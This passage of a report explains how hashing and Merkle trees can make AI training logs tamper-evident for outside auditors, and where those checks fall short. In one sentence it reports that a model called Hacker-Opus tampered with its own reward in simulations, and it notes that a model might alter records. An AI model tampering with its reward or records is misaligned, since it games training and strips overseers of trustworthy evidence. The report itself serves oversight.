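Hashes can also limit how much a developer has to reveal. In a Merkle tree, software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. To prove that one rollout belongs to a set of 2 million, the developer shows that rollout and about 21 other hashes (less than a kilobyte), and keeps the other rollouts private. If entries are short or predictable, the software should add a random number to each one before hashing, so that nobody can guess an entry and check the guess against its hash.

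Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the transparency chapter of the EU code requires signatories to protect their documentation from "unintended alterations". Ordinary backups might be enough to meet that standard. If an outsider held hashes of the records, deliberate alterations could be detected too, including any made by a model. This precaution is reasonable because Hacker-Opus tampered with its own reward in simulations.

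A matching hash doesn't prove that a record was accurate in the first place. If a faulty program logged the wrong reward, or someone edited a rollout before hashing it, the hash would still match. A hash can show that a deleted file once existed, but it can't restore the file.

Hashes also can't show that a log is complete. If nobody had logged the transcripts that Anthropic's first search missed, hashes would not have revealed them. For RL, an outsider can check the total number of entries, since 1,000 steps with 2,000 rollouts each should leave 2 million. Evaluations are harder to count because staff run them at irregular times, so the developer would have to register each one before it starts. A dishonest developer could also keep two logs and show them to different outsiders, who would notice only if they compared hashes.

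The hardest thing to prove is that a checkpoint came from the data and rewards in the log. Hashes of both show only that each existed by a certain date. To test this, an outsider could restore a saved training state, repeat the next few updates using the logged rollouts and rewards, and compare the result with the next saved weights. The two may not match exactly, because different hardware can round numbers differently. These small differences can grow with each update, so the repeated stretch should be short. With the middle storage plan, the outsider could start from the full state at step 400 and compare the weights at step 410.
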